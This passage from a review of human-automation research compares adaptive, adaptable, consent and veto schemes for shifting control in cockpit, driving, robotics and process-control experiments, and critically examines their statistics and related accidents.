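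Melman and colleagues suggest that the performance-based trigger was not sensitive enough, so the automation adapted too rarely. Operators might then have struggled for some time before getting help. Alternatively, people may have disliked being assessed, since every increase in automation was a sign that they had been doing badly. A more sensitive trigger would bring help sooner, but it would also remind people more often of their mistakes.

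The noise made the experiment a partial test of Rouse's argument. If people under stress cannot spare the attention to ask for help, adaptable control should perform worse than adaptive control in noise, but the experiment showed no clear disadvantage. The test was only partial because Rouse was concerned with people who have too much to do, and noise makes work more unpleasant without adding to it.

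Bailey and colleagues argued that the higher workload of their adaptable group might eventually worsen performance if people worked for longer than 45 minutes. Sauer's performance-based group worked for four hours, with more workload and fatigue than the other groups, and still did not perform clearly worse. Perhaps people can compensate for a long time by trying harder. With around a dozen people per scheme, though, only a large drop in performance would have been clear.

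The second experiment Melman and colleagues describe used a simulated robotic arm. Such arms carry out repairs and docking on the International Space Station, and they are awkward to control because the operator's camera view may not match the direction the arm moves. Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, compared fixed, adaptive and adaptable automation with a mixed-initiative hybrid of their own. The hybrid system chose the level of automation by default, but the operator could override it when she felt the need and had the time.

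According to Melman and colleagues, people reported higher workload with the adaptive scheme than with the adaptable one and liked it less, because they found its criteria for changing the level of automation confusing or inappropriate. But people who set the level themselves often picked the highest one, which left them with little to do. The hybrid scheme improved performance and reduced workload in routine scenarios, and operators preferred it to the fixed and adaptive schemes, but Li and colleagues attribute these benefits mainly to the same excessive use of high levels of automation.

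Someone who hands nearly everything to a machine will probably report low workload, whoever decided to do so. The low workload of Li's adaptable group is therefore poor evidence that choosing a level of automation is easy. An operator who has been doing very little also has an easy time until the automation fails and may then find it hard to take over, but the study tested only routine scenarios.

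### The results side by side

The table compares adaptive with adaptable control in each experiment. It lists the two adaptive schemes in the experiment by Sauer, Kao and Wastell separately because their results differed.

| Experiment | Trigger for the system's shifts | What operators could do in the adaptable scheme | Which scheme had higher workload | Performance and awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
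| Bailey and colleagues | Operator's EEG | Automate tracking for 10 seconds at a time | Adaptable | No significant difference in performance; better gauge awareness with adaptive control in the published version only |
| Kidwell and colleagues | Operator's performance | Set the level for image analysis at any time | Adaptable | Slightly better change detection but slower image analysis with adaptable control |
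| Sauer and colleagues, event-based | Events in the simulation | Shift control themselves | Neither stood out | No clear difference |
| Sauer and colleagues, performance-based | Operator's performance | Shift control themselves | Adaptive | No clear difference |
| Li and colleagues | Criteria that operators found confusing or inappropriate | Set the level of automation | Adaptive | The hybrid improved performance in routine scenarios |

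Workload varies much more clearly than performance, and in both directions. Kidwell and Sauer both used triggers based on performance but got opposite results on workload. This may be because the outcome depends on how good the trigger is and how much effort an operator needs to shift control herself.

### How much depends on the trigger

A performance-based trigger is hard to get right. In the first version that Ruff and Calhoun describe, the level of automation went up more often than it went down. The automation helped people at a high level perform well, so they seldom met the criteria for a decrease. The researchers then changed the thresholds to make decreases easier than increases. This kept operators at lower levels, and they still analysed images faster and more accurately than when the level was fixed. Sauer's trigger may have had the opposite fault and hardly responded.

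If quality is the explanation, a better trigger should produce better results when nothing else changes. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested whether tying the level of automation to performance made a difference. They suspected that any change of level might refresh an operator's attention. For one group the level changed with performance, and for the other it changed with time, at a frequency recorded in an earlier experiment. Among 24 participants, performance did not differ significantly between the groups. The comparison was not quite fair, because the performance-based group had significantly more changes, and Ruff and colleagues recommend a yoked design to resolve the question.

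The first experiment by Bailey and colleagues had a yoked design, and it too found no significant advantage in performance or workload for shifts matched to the person. But the workload estimate is too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The reported averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from roughly 16 points less workload to 7 points more when shifts followed the person's own brain signal.

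Bailey and colleagues cite experiments by Freeman and others in which the same engagement index triggered shifts designed either to steady a person's engagement or to drive it to extremes. People did better when the shifts were designed to steady it. Together with the complaints about the robotic arm and the anxiety in Sauer's performance-based group, this suggests that a poor trigger can make an adaptive system worse than the alternative. There is much less evidence that a carefully matched trigger is better than an arbitrary schedule.

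The operator needs to know why control shifted, even when the timing is right. An EEG trigger might time the help well but leave her puzzled by it. A review of adaptive automation by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concludes that such systems are more effective when they follow rules of etiquette like those among human crew members. A crew member, for example, would normally mention that she was taking over a job. The NRC also found relatively few guidelines for designing these systems in detail. This gives adaptable automation a practical advantage, since it doesn't need an automatic trigger. Sauer and his colleagues point out that it may be easier to design.

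### How much depends on the effort of switching

The effort of making a shift also differed between the experiments. In the flight tasks, help ended after 10 seconds, so operators soon had to decide again. In the drone simulation, they could change a level at will, but had to interrupt several other tasks to do it. In Sauer's experiment, they had three hours of training and a plant that largely ran itself. Adaptable control should therefore have added the most workload in the flight tasks and the least in the plant. The results fit this. Having control added 13 points of workload in the flight tasks, while adaptable control did not stand out as demanding in the plant. But training, session length and triggers also differed, so the pattern is only suggestive.

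The 10-second limit could matter a lot because of the break-even rule for switching on an aid. The operator is worse off if noticing the need, pressing the key and picking up the joystick again take more attention than the aid saves in that time. Bailey and colleagues interpret their participants' low use of the automation as a preference for manual control, which other researchers had also observed. The low use may instead have been a sensible response to help that lasted only 10 seconds.

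Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that 10 seconds may have been the wrong length, and they suggest longer spells or letting operators decide the length. An experiment that varied only the length of the spells could separate two possible sources of the extra workload. If the extra workload comes mainly from making each shift and recovering from it, it should fall as spells get longer and shifts become rarer. If it comes mainly from constantly checking one's own performance, longer spells should help much less, because an operator tracking by hand would still have to watch for the moment to press the key. In that case, a system that prompted operators when they needed help might do more good than longer spells.

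The effort of switching may also affect how much automation people use. Most of the students in the flight tasks used it about 7% of the time, while operators of the robotic arm often set the highest level available. Part of this difference could arise because a setting that lasts as long as the operator wants is more useful to her than one that runs out in 10 seconds. Her workload can then fall both because she makes fewer decisions and because the machine does more of her work. To separate these effects in the robotic-arm task, Li and colleagues would have needed a yoked group with the same high levels of automation but no control over them.

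## Direct comparisons in driving and work with robots

In the cockpit, process-control and drone simulations, any poor result for adaptive automation could have been due to a poor trigger. A driving experiment by Melman and colleagues largely rules out that explanation. When the automation was adaptive, the car changed its steering at places the researchers had chosen in advance as suitable. When drivers made the changes themselves, they saw arrows recommending the same changes at the same places.

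### Steering that changes with the road

The experiment varied the steering gain, which is how far the front wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel. To turn the front wheels one degree, the driver had to turn the steering wheel 25 degrees at the low setting and 12.5 degrees at the high setting. High gain saves effort in sharp curves but makes it harder to hold a steady line on a fast, straight road.

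Twenty-four drivers aged 22 to 30, mostly male students, drove the same 14.3 km simulated road four times at a fixed 100 km/h. They first made 34 lane changes through slower traffic, then drove along an empty straight and through a series of curves. The gain stayed low on one drive and high on another. On a third drive, the car switched to high gain when the traffic became dense, back to low when it thinned out, and to high again 100 metres before the curves. On the remaining drive, the driver switched the gain with two buttons behind the steering wheel and could ignore the arrows.

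In the curves, drivers did better when the car made the changes. The distance between their leftmost and rightmost positions averaged 2.81 metres, compared with 3.27 metres when they made the changes themselves. They rated their effort at 2.29 instead of 2.92 on a seven-point scale, and their sideways speed was slightly lower. Melman and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.57 for these differences, all narrowly statistically significant. Each effect size is the average difference between the two drives divided by the standard deviation of that difference across drivers. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.6 means that about 73% of drivers did better with the car's changes. The two systems did not differ significantly on the straight, during overtaking or in overall workload.

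Melman and colleagues offer two explanations: some drivers had the wrong setting part of the time, and deciding when to switch took effort. Drivers had high gain for 93% of the curved section on average, and one driver who kept low gain throughout accounts for more than half of the other 7%. But the lane-keeping score depends on the widest excursions, so a few seconds at the wrong setting in a sharp curve could worsen it.

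The difference in effort is less convincing. In the curves, the car steered the same way whether it had just switched to high gain or had been there all along, and lane-keeping was almost identical. Yet drivers rated their effort at 2.29 when the car had just switched and 2.71 when it had not. The steering in the curves cannot explain that gap, but chance or the memory of an uncomfortable straight could. Either could also explain part of the gap in effort between changes made by the car and changes made by the driver.

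The arrows told drivers when to switch, so drivers only had to notice an arrow, decide whether to follow it and press a button. Even this seems to have delayed about five drivers, who were slow to return to low gain after overtaking, but about ten switched to high gain for the curves before the arrow appeared. Without arrows, drivers might have done worse. But a real car would also have to find the right places to switch, and the experiment does not show how well drivers would do with a car that sometimes got them wrong.

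The drivers' preferences were split. Twelve ranked the car-controlled system first, but ten ranked it third or fourth, and the average rank implies that five of those ten put it last, behind both fixed settings. Nine ranked the driver-controlled system first, and only four ranked it third or fourth. When the researchers asked directly, 13 drivers preferred to make the changes themselves and 11 to leave them to the car.

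Melman and colleagues suggest that some drivers disliked the unpredictable changes or the lack of choice. Steering preferences probably matter too, since people who ranked fixed low gain more highly were also more likely to choose low gain when they had the buttons. Drivers who disagreed with the researchers about the best setting could choose their own only with the buttons, so an automatic trigger that suits the average driver can still be wrong for them.

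### A robot that slows down when someone comes close

Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025) made a similar comparison with a real robot arm in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*. The title is a reply to a 2022 paper by Gloria Calhoun, who argued for adaptable automation and found ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation. Each participant assembled four gearboxes with the robot. It held the gears while the participant inserted shafts and bearings, and later placed screws for the participant to fasten.

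In the adaptive group, a camera tracked the participant's head and hands. The robot moved at full speed when they were more than 0.75 metres away, slowed as they came closer and stopped at 0.25 metres. In the adaptable group, participants could choose 30%, 65% or 100% of full speed with three buttons. In the static group, the speed stayed at 65%.

The researchers recruited 31 people and analysed the results of 27, excluding four because of a failed manipulation check. The groups were small and uneven.

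| Measure | Adaptive (6 people) | Adaptable (11 people) | Static (10 people) | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 8.46 | 6.91 | 4.68 | Adaptive and static |
| Task demands | 1.83 | 2.52 | 1.70 | Adaptable and static |
| Robot's time per gearbox, in seconds | 320 | 381 | 446 | All three pairs |

The adaptive group rated the workplace as a better fit for them than the static group did, and the adaptable group reported more autonomy than the static group. The adaptive and adaptable groups differed significantly from each other only in production time (p = 0.023).

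Production time is weak evidence here because it mostly measures how long the robot took to move, and the experiment varied the robot's speed. Berretta and colleagues call the comparison with the static group somewhat "unfair", since that robot could never go faster than 65%. If all of the static group's 446 seconds scaled with speed, a robot fixed at 100% would take about 290 seconds, less than in either of the other groups. Any advantage of the adaptive robot would then have to be in safety near people's hands or in how the work felt. Its participants gave the lowest ratings of the three groups for safety and comfort, although the difference was not significant.

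The extra demands of the buttons may fade with practice. Ratings in the adaptable group fell from 3.09 after the first gearbox to 1.73 after the fourth, close to the static group's 1.4. But the adaptive group's ratings also fell, from 2.67 to 1.33, so the gap between adaptive and adaptable hardly changed.

### Asking a robot for help

A robot can also take over whole steps of a job. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016) had 18 people arrange objects on a tray with a two-armed robot. Each person worked with three versions of the robot. One moved an object only when the participant said "Robot, can you help me?" A reactive version helped when the task had not progressed within an expected time. A proactive version helped whenever it could without getting in the way.

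The proactive robot did about half of the work, averaging 2.17 of four moves in one task and 3.00 of six in the other. People who had to ask the robot for help gave it a similar share. The reactive robot averaged only 1.17 and 1.56 moves, little more than the one move in each task that only the robot could make.

Both tasks took significantly longer when people had to ask the robot to act than when it was proactive, and people spent more time idle. Part of the delay came from participants who asked the robot to do everything it could, since it moved objects far more slowly than they did. Still, people rated the interaction equally highly in both conditions, and they rated the reactive robot lower than either.

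At the end, 13 of the 18 participants ranked the proactive robot first, four preferred to ask for help and one chose the reactive robot. Fourteen ranked the reactive robot last. The robot started helping on its own in both the most and least popular versions, so comparing asking with only one of them would have given a misleading answer about initiative. The reactive robot's trigger resembles the performance-based triggers in the earlier simulations, because help arrives only after the person runs into difficulty. Some participants described that robot as "lazy" or "hesitant". One deliberately worked more slowly to give it time to help, which defeats the purpose of such a trigger.

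Munzer and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration*, also found that people preferred a robot that decided when to help over one that needed an instruction for every action, although they were more afraid of it. The preferred robot also gradually learned how to support its partner, so people may have been responding to its learning as well as its initiative. In *Robot initiative in a team learning task increases the rhythm of interaction*, Ivaldi, Anzalone and colleagues (2014) had people teach objects to a humanoid robot and found that the robot's initiative quickened the interaction but did not increase perceived engagement.

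### Taking over a remote robot

Driving a robot through a damaged building takes continuous attention, unlike the brief job of moving one object. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) studied switching between two ways of driving. The operator could steer with a joypad, or click on a map and let the robot drive itself to that point.

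Their software started a shift when the robot made too little progress. It compared the robot's speed with the speed that an ideal planner would recommend on the known map. To avoid reacting to every brief slowdown, it smoothed the difference:

*E*(now) = 0.06 × *e* + 0.94 × *E*(before)

Here *e* is the latest shortfall in speed and *E* is the smoothed one. In the first version, the software shifted control when *E* exceeded 0.07 metres per second. If the robot gets stuck and *e* stays at its maximum of 0.1, *E* passes that threshold at the twentieth reading. This version switched too often in a pilot test, so Chiou and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with graded rules. They also programmed the software not to intervene while the robot was reversing, since whoever was driving was probably already correcting the problem.

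In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a small arena. Sensor noise sometimes hampered the self-driving mode, and a puzzle about rotated shapes sometimes distracted the operator. In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot in a university building to search for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims.

| Experiment | Who could shift control | Completion time | Workload | Shifts per trial |
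|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator only | 418.5 seconds | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation | Software only | 392.3 seconds | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation | Either | 374.2 seconds | 33.2 | 13.6, including 1.3 by the software |
| Real robot | Nobody, manual driving only | 366.3 seconds | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot | Operator only | 327.9 seconds | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Either | 349.5 seconds | 29.9 | 15.1, including 3.4 by the software |

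In the simulation, operators were slowest and reported the most workload when they alone could shift control. But the results for that scheme came from an experiment the same people had done seven months earlier in the same arena, so they had more practice when they used the other two schemes. When either side could shift control, the software started only about one shift in ten, and for four people it started none. So few shifts seem unlikely to have saved 44 seconds, though Chiou and colleagues suggest that operators may have concentrated better because they knew the software would step in.

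The comparison between the software-only and mixed-initiative schemes is fairer, because people tried both in the same experiment, in varying order. They finished 18 seconds sooner when they could also shift control themselves, but their workload was about 4 points higher, a difference of borderline significance. This fits the view that deciding when to shift takes effort, but here the effort seems to have improved performance.

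With the real robot, letting the software shift control no longer seemed to help. Operators were significantly faster than with manual driving when only they could shift control, but not when the software could too. The mixed-initiative scheme was 22 seconds slower than the operator-only scheme, but this difference was not significant. Each person in this experiment tried all three schemes in varying order, so practice is a less likely explanation for the results.

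Chiou and colleagues identify conflict over control as one of the main problems. Operators made about 11.7 shifts of their own with the software active, compared with 9.1 without it, possibly because they were reversing some of its decisions. Trials with more software shifts also took longer, but this correlation doesn't show whether the shifts caused the delays, because slow progress also triggered the shifts.

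Testing in the building also revealed a weakness in the trigger. The researchers had put an unmapped box in one office. The ideal planner did not account for it, so an operator who slowed down to squeeze past could appear to be driving badly. A later switching system considered the operator's state and intentions. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) reports that this system had fewer conflicts over control and fewer collisions than the earlier software, though the tests were in simulation.

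### Adjusting a setting or handing over a task

System-initiated changes probably cause less trouble when they only adjust a setting, such as steering gain or robot speed, than when they transfer control. After an adjustment, the person is still doing the same job. A driver keeps hold of the steering wheel throughout and can usually compensate for a badly timed change. An operator who takes back control of a remote robot first has to work out where it is and what it was about to do.

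The results are consistent with this. Adaptive control did well with steering and robot speed, while software that could take over the driving did not clearly help in a real building. But the triggers also differed. The car had a list of suitable places and the factory robot measured distance directly, while the remote robot's software had to infer from slow progress that something was wrong. Baraglia's tray experiment suggests the trigger matters a great deal. The robot took over whole steps in every version, yet people liked robot-initiated help most with one trigger and least with another.

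Changes of setting can also be substantial. When the steering gain doubles, the same movement of the steering wheel turns the front wheels twice as far. Melman and colleagues cite a lane-changing study in which drivers needed several attempts to get used to a new gain. In their own experiment, the car phased in each change over 3.5 seconds to prevent a dangerous jolt. Handing over a whole task gradually is harder than phasing in a change of setting.

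Continuous settings also make it less clear who starts a shift. Berretta's adaptive robot recalculated its speed five times a second, and a person could not adjust it that often with three buttons. The adaptive and adaptable groups therefore differed in how finely the speed could change as well as in who changed it. Berretta and colleagues also suggest that people in the adaptive group may have felt in control because they could slow the robot by moving closer. The system made each change, but participants could predict and cause it.

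A yoked control group would not separate these effects safely, because a robot that followed another person's distances might speed up just as the participant reached in. A fairer test would give the adaptable group a foot pedal that varied the speed smoothly. Both groups could then make equally fine adjustments, and participants using the pedal would have their hands free for the gearbox.

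## Experiments that give the operator consent or a veto

In most of the experiments so far, either the operator or the machine made every shift of control, and the other had no say. A designer can also let the machine start a shift but give the operator some power to accept, refuse or undo it. The main ways of doing this differ most clearly in what happens when the operator is too busy to respond.

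| Design | What the machine does | What the operator does | If she is too busy to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests a shift | Makes the shift herself if she agrees | Nothing changes |
| Consent | Proposes a shift | Says yes, and the machine makes the shift | Nothing changes |
| Veto | Announces a shift and waits for a set time | Objects if she disagrees | The shift goes ahead |
| Override | Makes the shift at once | Reverses it afterwards if she disagrees | The shift stands |

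Designs that advise the operator or ask for her consent can leave her without help when she is too overloaded to respond. Rouse's argument against operator-initiated shifts therefore still applies to these designs, though less strongly, since she no longer has to notice that she needs help. Veto and override designs help her even if she doesn't respond, but they also carry out mistaken shifts that she is too busy to stop. As in Inagaki's take-off example, the safer default depends on how often the machine is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

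A veto design that gives the operator too little time to object before the automation acts is in effect an override design. But if the wait is very long, the automation's help may arrive after the busy spell has passed.

Override designs, such as the hybrid that Li and colleagues tested with the robotic arm, also assume that the operator can see what the machine has done and knows how to undo it. Undoing an action can be much harder in an aircraft. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, cites a study of airline pilots in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation came from reprogramming it, not from taking manual control. He also describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people. The copilot had accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway, and the crew fought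 the autopilot without realising why it was counteracting their inputs. At that time, the design did not let them override it by pushing against the controls.

### Asking Army pilots or acting without them

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested whether automation should ask the operator before taking over a task or act without asking. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 qualified Army pilots, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, used the laboratory's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Each pilot completed four 10-minute sessions under different conditions, in varying order. The computer could take over any of the four tasks, but it performed only about as well as a novice or slightly better, with target scores of 85 out of 100 for tracking and 80 for the other tasks.

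The trigger used workload scores from a model rather than measurements of the pilot's own state. The researchers had scored all 192 combinations of task demands with the model, and the software applied these scores as the session ran. The software also had the session's script, so it could project workload five seconds ahead. When the score rose above an upper limit, the software picked the task whose automation would relieve the pilot most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to give back to the pilot.

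In the sessions with voluntary handoffs, each task had a switch in the lower left corner of the screen, and the software showed its choice by changing the switch's colour. Red meant that the pilot should consider handing the task over, and green that she should consider taking it back. Nothing changed unless she used the switch. In the sessions with forced handoffs, the software made the change itself, and the pilot could not refuse it, reverse it or start a change of her own.

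Voluntary handoffs count as advice under the table's definitions, because the pilot operates the switch herself. Operating it takes about as much effort as answering yes to a request for consent. Forced handoffs give the pilot less control than either a veto or an override design. The experiment can therefore show whether pilots do better with a say in the handoff than with none, but not whether consent is better than a veto. It also had no yoked control group, so the amount and timing of automation could differ between the two conditions.

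The experiment also varied the display. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the two limits, and gave the pilot some control over how the software made its decisions. Vogl and colleagues call the display transparent with the panel and opaque without it.

| Measure | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
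| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload on the NASA Task Load Index | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Communications score (0 to 100) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

### What the pilots knew

Vogl and colleagues combined their measures into composite scores for situation awareness, trust and workload. They report effects as η², roughly the share of variation in a score associated with the difference between conditions, after setting aside stable differences between people. Voluntary handoffs had a large effect on awareness (η² = .58), a smaller one on trust (η² = .34) and no significant effect on workload. The extra panel did affect workload (η² = .35), and Vogl and colleagues interpret this effect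 as an increase.

The gain in awareness came from comprehension, which the software tested with questions at unpredictable moments. Comprehension scores averaged about 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, and the advantage appeared with and without the panel. Supporters of adaptable automation expect this kind of benefit when operators make a change themselves.

One of the comprehension questions, however, was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and a pilot who has just operated the switches is more likely to know the answer. That knowledge is valuable, since a pilot without it may neglect a task that is hers again. But the comprehension result is weaker evidence that she understood the rest of the situation better. Perception scores, which covered things such as which warning lights were on, were significantly worse with voluntary handoffs, perhaps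 because considering the suggestions took some attention away from the displays.

Vogl and colleagues write that pilots were better at projection, the ability to anticipate what comes next, without the panel, but the averages they report are much higher with it. The lowest average, 0.21, has a standard deviation of 0.41, which is about what you would get if five of 24 people answered a single all-or-nothing question correctly. The other averages have much smaller standard deviations, so the questions may not have been comparable across conditions.

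The two design features also interacted in their effect on awareness (η² = .24, p = .012). Vogl and colleagues conclude that awareness was best with voluntary handoffs and no panel, and worst with forced handoffs and the panel. The comprehension scores support that ranking, since they were lowest in that last condition. But the same condition had the highest scores for perception and projection, so a designer who cared most about anticipating events would draw the opposite conclusion from these averages.

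### Whether the pilots trusted the automation

The trust result depends mainly on where pilots looked. Only one individual trust measure differed significantly between voluntary and forced handoffs, and only just (p = .049). That measure was the share of pilots' gaze on the fuel task that fell in periods when the computer was running it. Their answers to a trust questionnaire hardly changed.

Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as a sign of better-calibrated trust. But calibrated trust matches the automation's reliability, which was the same in every session. Because the automation aimed for a score of only 80 out of 100, looking less could also reflect complacency. Or pilots may have handed over the fuel task when it needed little attention, which they could do only in the voluntary condition.

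Vogl and colleagues also argue that forced handoffs inflated the pilots' reliance on automation, but the averages don't show this. Pilots relied on automation 6% and 14% of the time with forced handoffs, and 15% and 9% of the time with voluntary ones. The researchers do not report how often pilots followed a suggestion, which would measure their trust in the automation more directly.

### Whether the panel raised workload

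The claim that the panel raised workload is doubtful. Neither the questionnaire scores nor the ratings that pilots gave every 30 seconds changed significantly with the panel. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two individual workload measures changed significantly, a score for multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to warning lights. Vogl and colleagues write that both got worse with the panel, but both improved in their table of results. Multitasking efficiency, for example, averaged 0.62 and 0.64 without the panel and 0.76 and 0.83 with it.

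One possible explanation is that the researchers reversed these scores so that higher values meant more workload, and later read them as if they had not been reversed. If the table is right, the experiment gives little support to their advice to hide the panel during demanding flying. The advice may still be sensible because a panel is one more thing to look at.

The interaction on workload (η² = .29, p = .006) has a similar problem. Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs with the panel produced the highest workload, but pilots gave that condition the lowest average rating on the questionnaire. No individual workload measure showed a significant interaction after correction.

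The comparison between voluntary and forced handoffs is clearer. Workload ratings on the questionnaire averaged 60.8 with voluntary handoffs and 61.6 with forced ones. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of giving pilots the choice, from roughly 4 points less workload to 2 points more. In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, control over the automation added 13 points, far outside this range.

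The coloured switches may explain the difference. Bailey's participants had to keep checking whether they needed help, while the Army pilots could wait for a switch to change colour. This fits the idea that watching for the moment to shift is more tiring than making the shift. The participants and the automation also differed between the studies, so the comparison is not a clean test of that idea.

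The workload that the model calculated varied much more between pilots when handoffs were voluntary. With forced handoffs, the averages were about 23, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6. With voluntary handoffs, the averages were 25 and 26, which is not significantly higher, but the standard deviations were above 8. Some pilots evidently had a very different workload from the one the software was trying to maintain. If suggestions are meant to protect the pilots closest to overload, the highest workloads matter more than the average.

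Communications scores were much higher with voluntary handoffs than with forced ones (p < .001). Pilots may have talked to air traffic control better when the software did not interrupt them. They may also have handed communications to the computer more often, which would raise the score even if they did no better themselves, because the computer's target was well above what pilots achieved with forced handoffs.

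Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and included few mid-career pilots, that real designs offer more than two degrees of transparency or control, and that trust may take longer than one session to develop. They also note that a desktop simulation lacks the stakes, complexity and motion of flight. They still recommend voluntary handoffs as the default in Army aviation, with forced ones for emergencies. The comprehension scores give that recommendation some support. The experiment included no emergency in which waiting for a pilot's answer could have been disastrous, so it does not show when a handoff should be forced.

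### Saying yes without seeing the problem

The Army pilots' decision was easy in one respect because a red switch stood for a single task, and they could see at once what the computer did with it. Airline pilots often have to approve plans whose consequences are harder to see. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them clearances, which are instructions on where and how to fly. The automation could act on a clearance only with the pilot's consent.

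Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught. Either the clearance contained incompatible goals, or it made sense but the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out incorrectly. Pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly when the problem was in the automation's actions, and worst when the automation was going to do more than they expected.

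Olson gives an example of automation that does more than expected. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means an approach from the other direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the pilot to keep to those limits. The pilot has agreed to a change of runway and has no particular reason to check the altitudes.

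Better-informed pilots would catch more of these errors, but putting the information somewhere in the cockpit isn't enough. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page that revealed an error still failed to notice it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current aircraft were less likely to notice when the system handled a clearance wrongly than pilots with either fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

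The problem can get worse when pilots do not have to enter clearances themselves, because typing in a number, though slower, makes them read it. Olson's 1999 simulator study included a system that loaded clearances into the aircraft's automation for them. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the one they were flying at. When the aircraft then climbed, some of them looked for a fault in the autopilot.

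These pilots were approving flight plans, not changes in who did a task, so the results apply only indirectly to changes of control. But the same difficulty should arise whenever a change of control affects more than the task being handed over. For example, an operator who agrees to let the machine manage her fuel may not realise that it will also change her route.

A veto design would not have helped the pilots who missed a conflict. A pilot who sees nothing wrong approves the action in a consent design and stays silent in a veto design, so the automation acts either way. The two designs produce different results only when the operator doesn't respond, or when having to respond makes the operator look more carefully. Designers who choose consent because it seems safer are relying on that extra care, which time pressure reduces.

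### Whether a request is another task

*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes an experiment that compared shifts of control suggested by the computer with those it imposed. The researchers assumed that having to accept a suggestion adds to the operator's load. They expected imposed shifts to suit the automation of analysis and decision-making, but thought operators should keep some control when the computer gathered information or carried out actions. The Army experiment handed over whole tasks, so it cannot show whether the value of consent depends on which of these stages is automated.

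An experiment with AutoCAMS, the simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, compared three ways of having operators choose the level of automation. Sixty people trained for four hours and then worked for four hours, partly in quiet and partly under noise. One group could choose the level freely, one received prompts, and one had to choose. Unlike in the Army's forced handoffs, operators in this "forced choice" group still made the decision themselves, but they could not ignore it.

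All three schemes reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy. Forced choice had marginal advantages over the other two, which suggests that having to make decisions about automation was not a serious burden. Still, an operator may have time to answer a question in a noisy room but not during an emergency descent. Because everyone in the experiment chose their own level of automation, it doesn't show how automatic shifts would have compared.

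Pilots seem to recognise that limit. In the survey reported in *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred automation that acts only with their consent. Their preference shifted towards automation that acts on its own when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. A system could follow this pattern by asking for consent when there is time for an answer and otherwise acting unless the operator vetoes it. The operator would then have to know which rule was in force, or she might wait for a request while the system was already acting.

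Consent can therefore keep much of the advantage of both purely adaptive and purely adaptable automation, as long as the proposal is simple and the operator has a few seconds to consider it. The machine monitors for when help is needed, and the operator knows about the change because she approved it. In the Army experiment, requiring consent did not measurably increase rated workload. Olson and Sarter's pilots had the harder task of judging whether a proposal was good, and under time pressure they often failed.

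The Army experiment did not test how often pilots refuse a bad suggestion, because the software always proposed the shift that its model rated as most useful. A version in which the software occasionally proposed handing over the wrong task, at busy and quiet moments, would test this. It would also show whether workload in the voluntary condition stays low once pilots know they have to check the proposals.

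## Mode errors, surprise and the announcement of shifts

An operator who is asked for consent at least knows that a shift of control is coming. When the system makes the shift by itself, she has to notice it while she is busy with something else, and the worst problems begin when she misses it.

### How an unnoticed shift does harm

Suppose the computer has been running the fuel pumps and returns control to the operator. She misses the change and leaves the pumps alone, thinking the computer is still running them. Nothing looks wrong at first because the tanks take a few minutes to run low. By the time she finds the error, she has less time to correct it. Afterwards she trusts the system less and keeps checking whether she or the computer is running the pumps.

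That checking can cancel the benefit of the automation. The aid in the earlier break-even example saved 0.3 seconds of attention for every second it ran. An operator who looks at it for one second in every five uses up two-thirds of that saving, and one who looks for one second in every three would be better off without the aid.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket after a similar sequence. Its autopilot normally used GPS to hold the ship on course. When the antenna cable frayed, the autopilot lost the signal and switched to dead reckoning, which did not correct for wind and tide. The equipment did not make the change obvious, and the officers kept trusting the position on their electronic display. The ship drifted several miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

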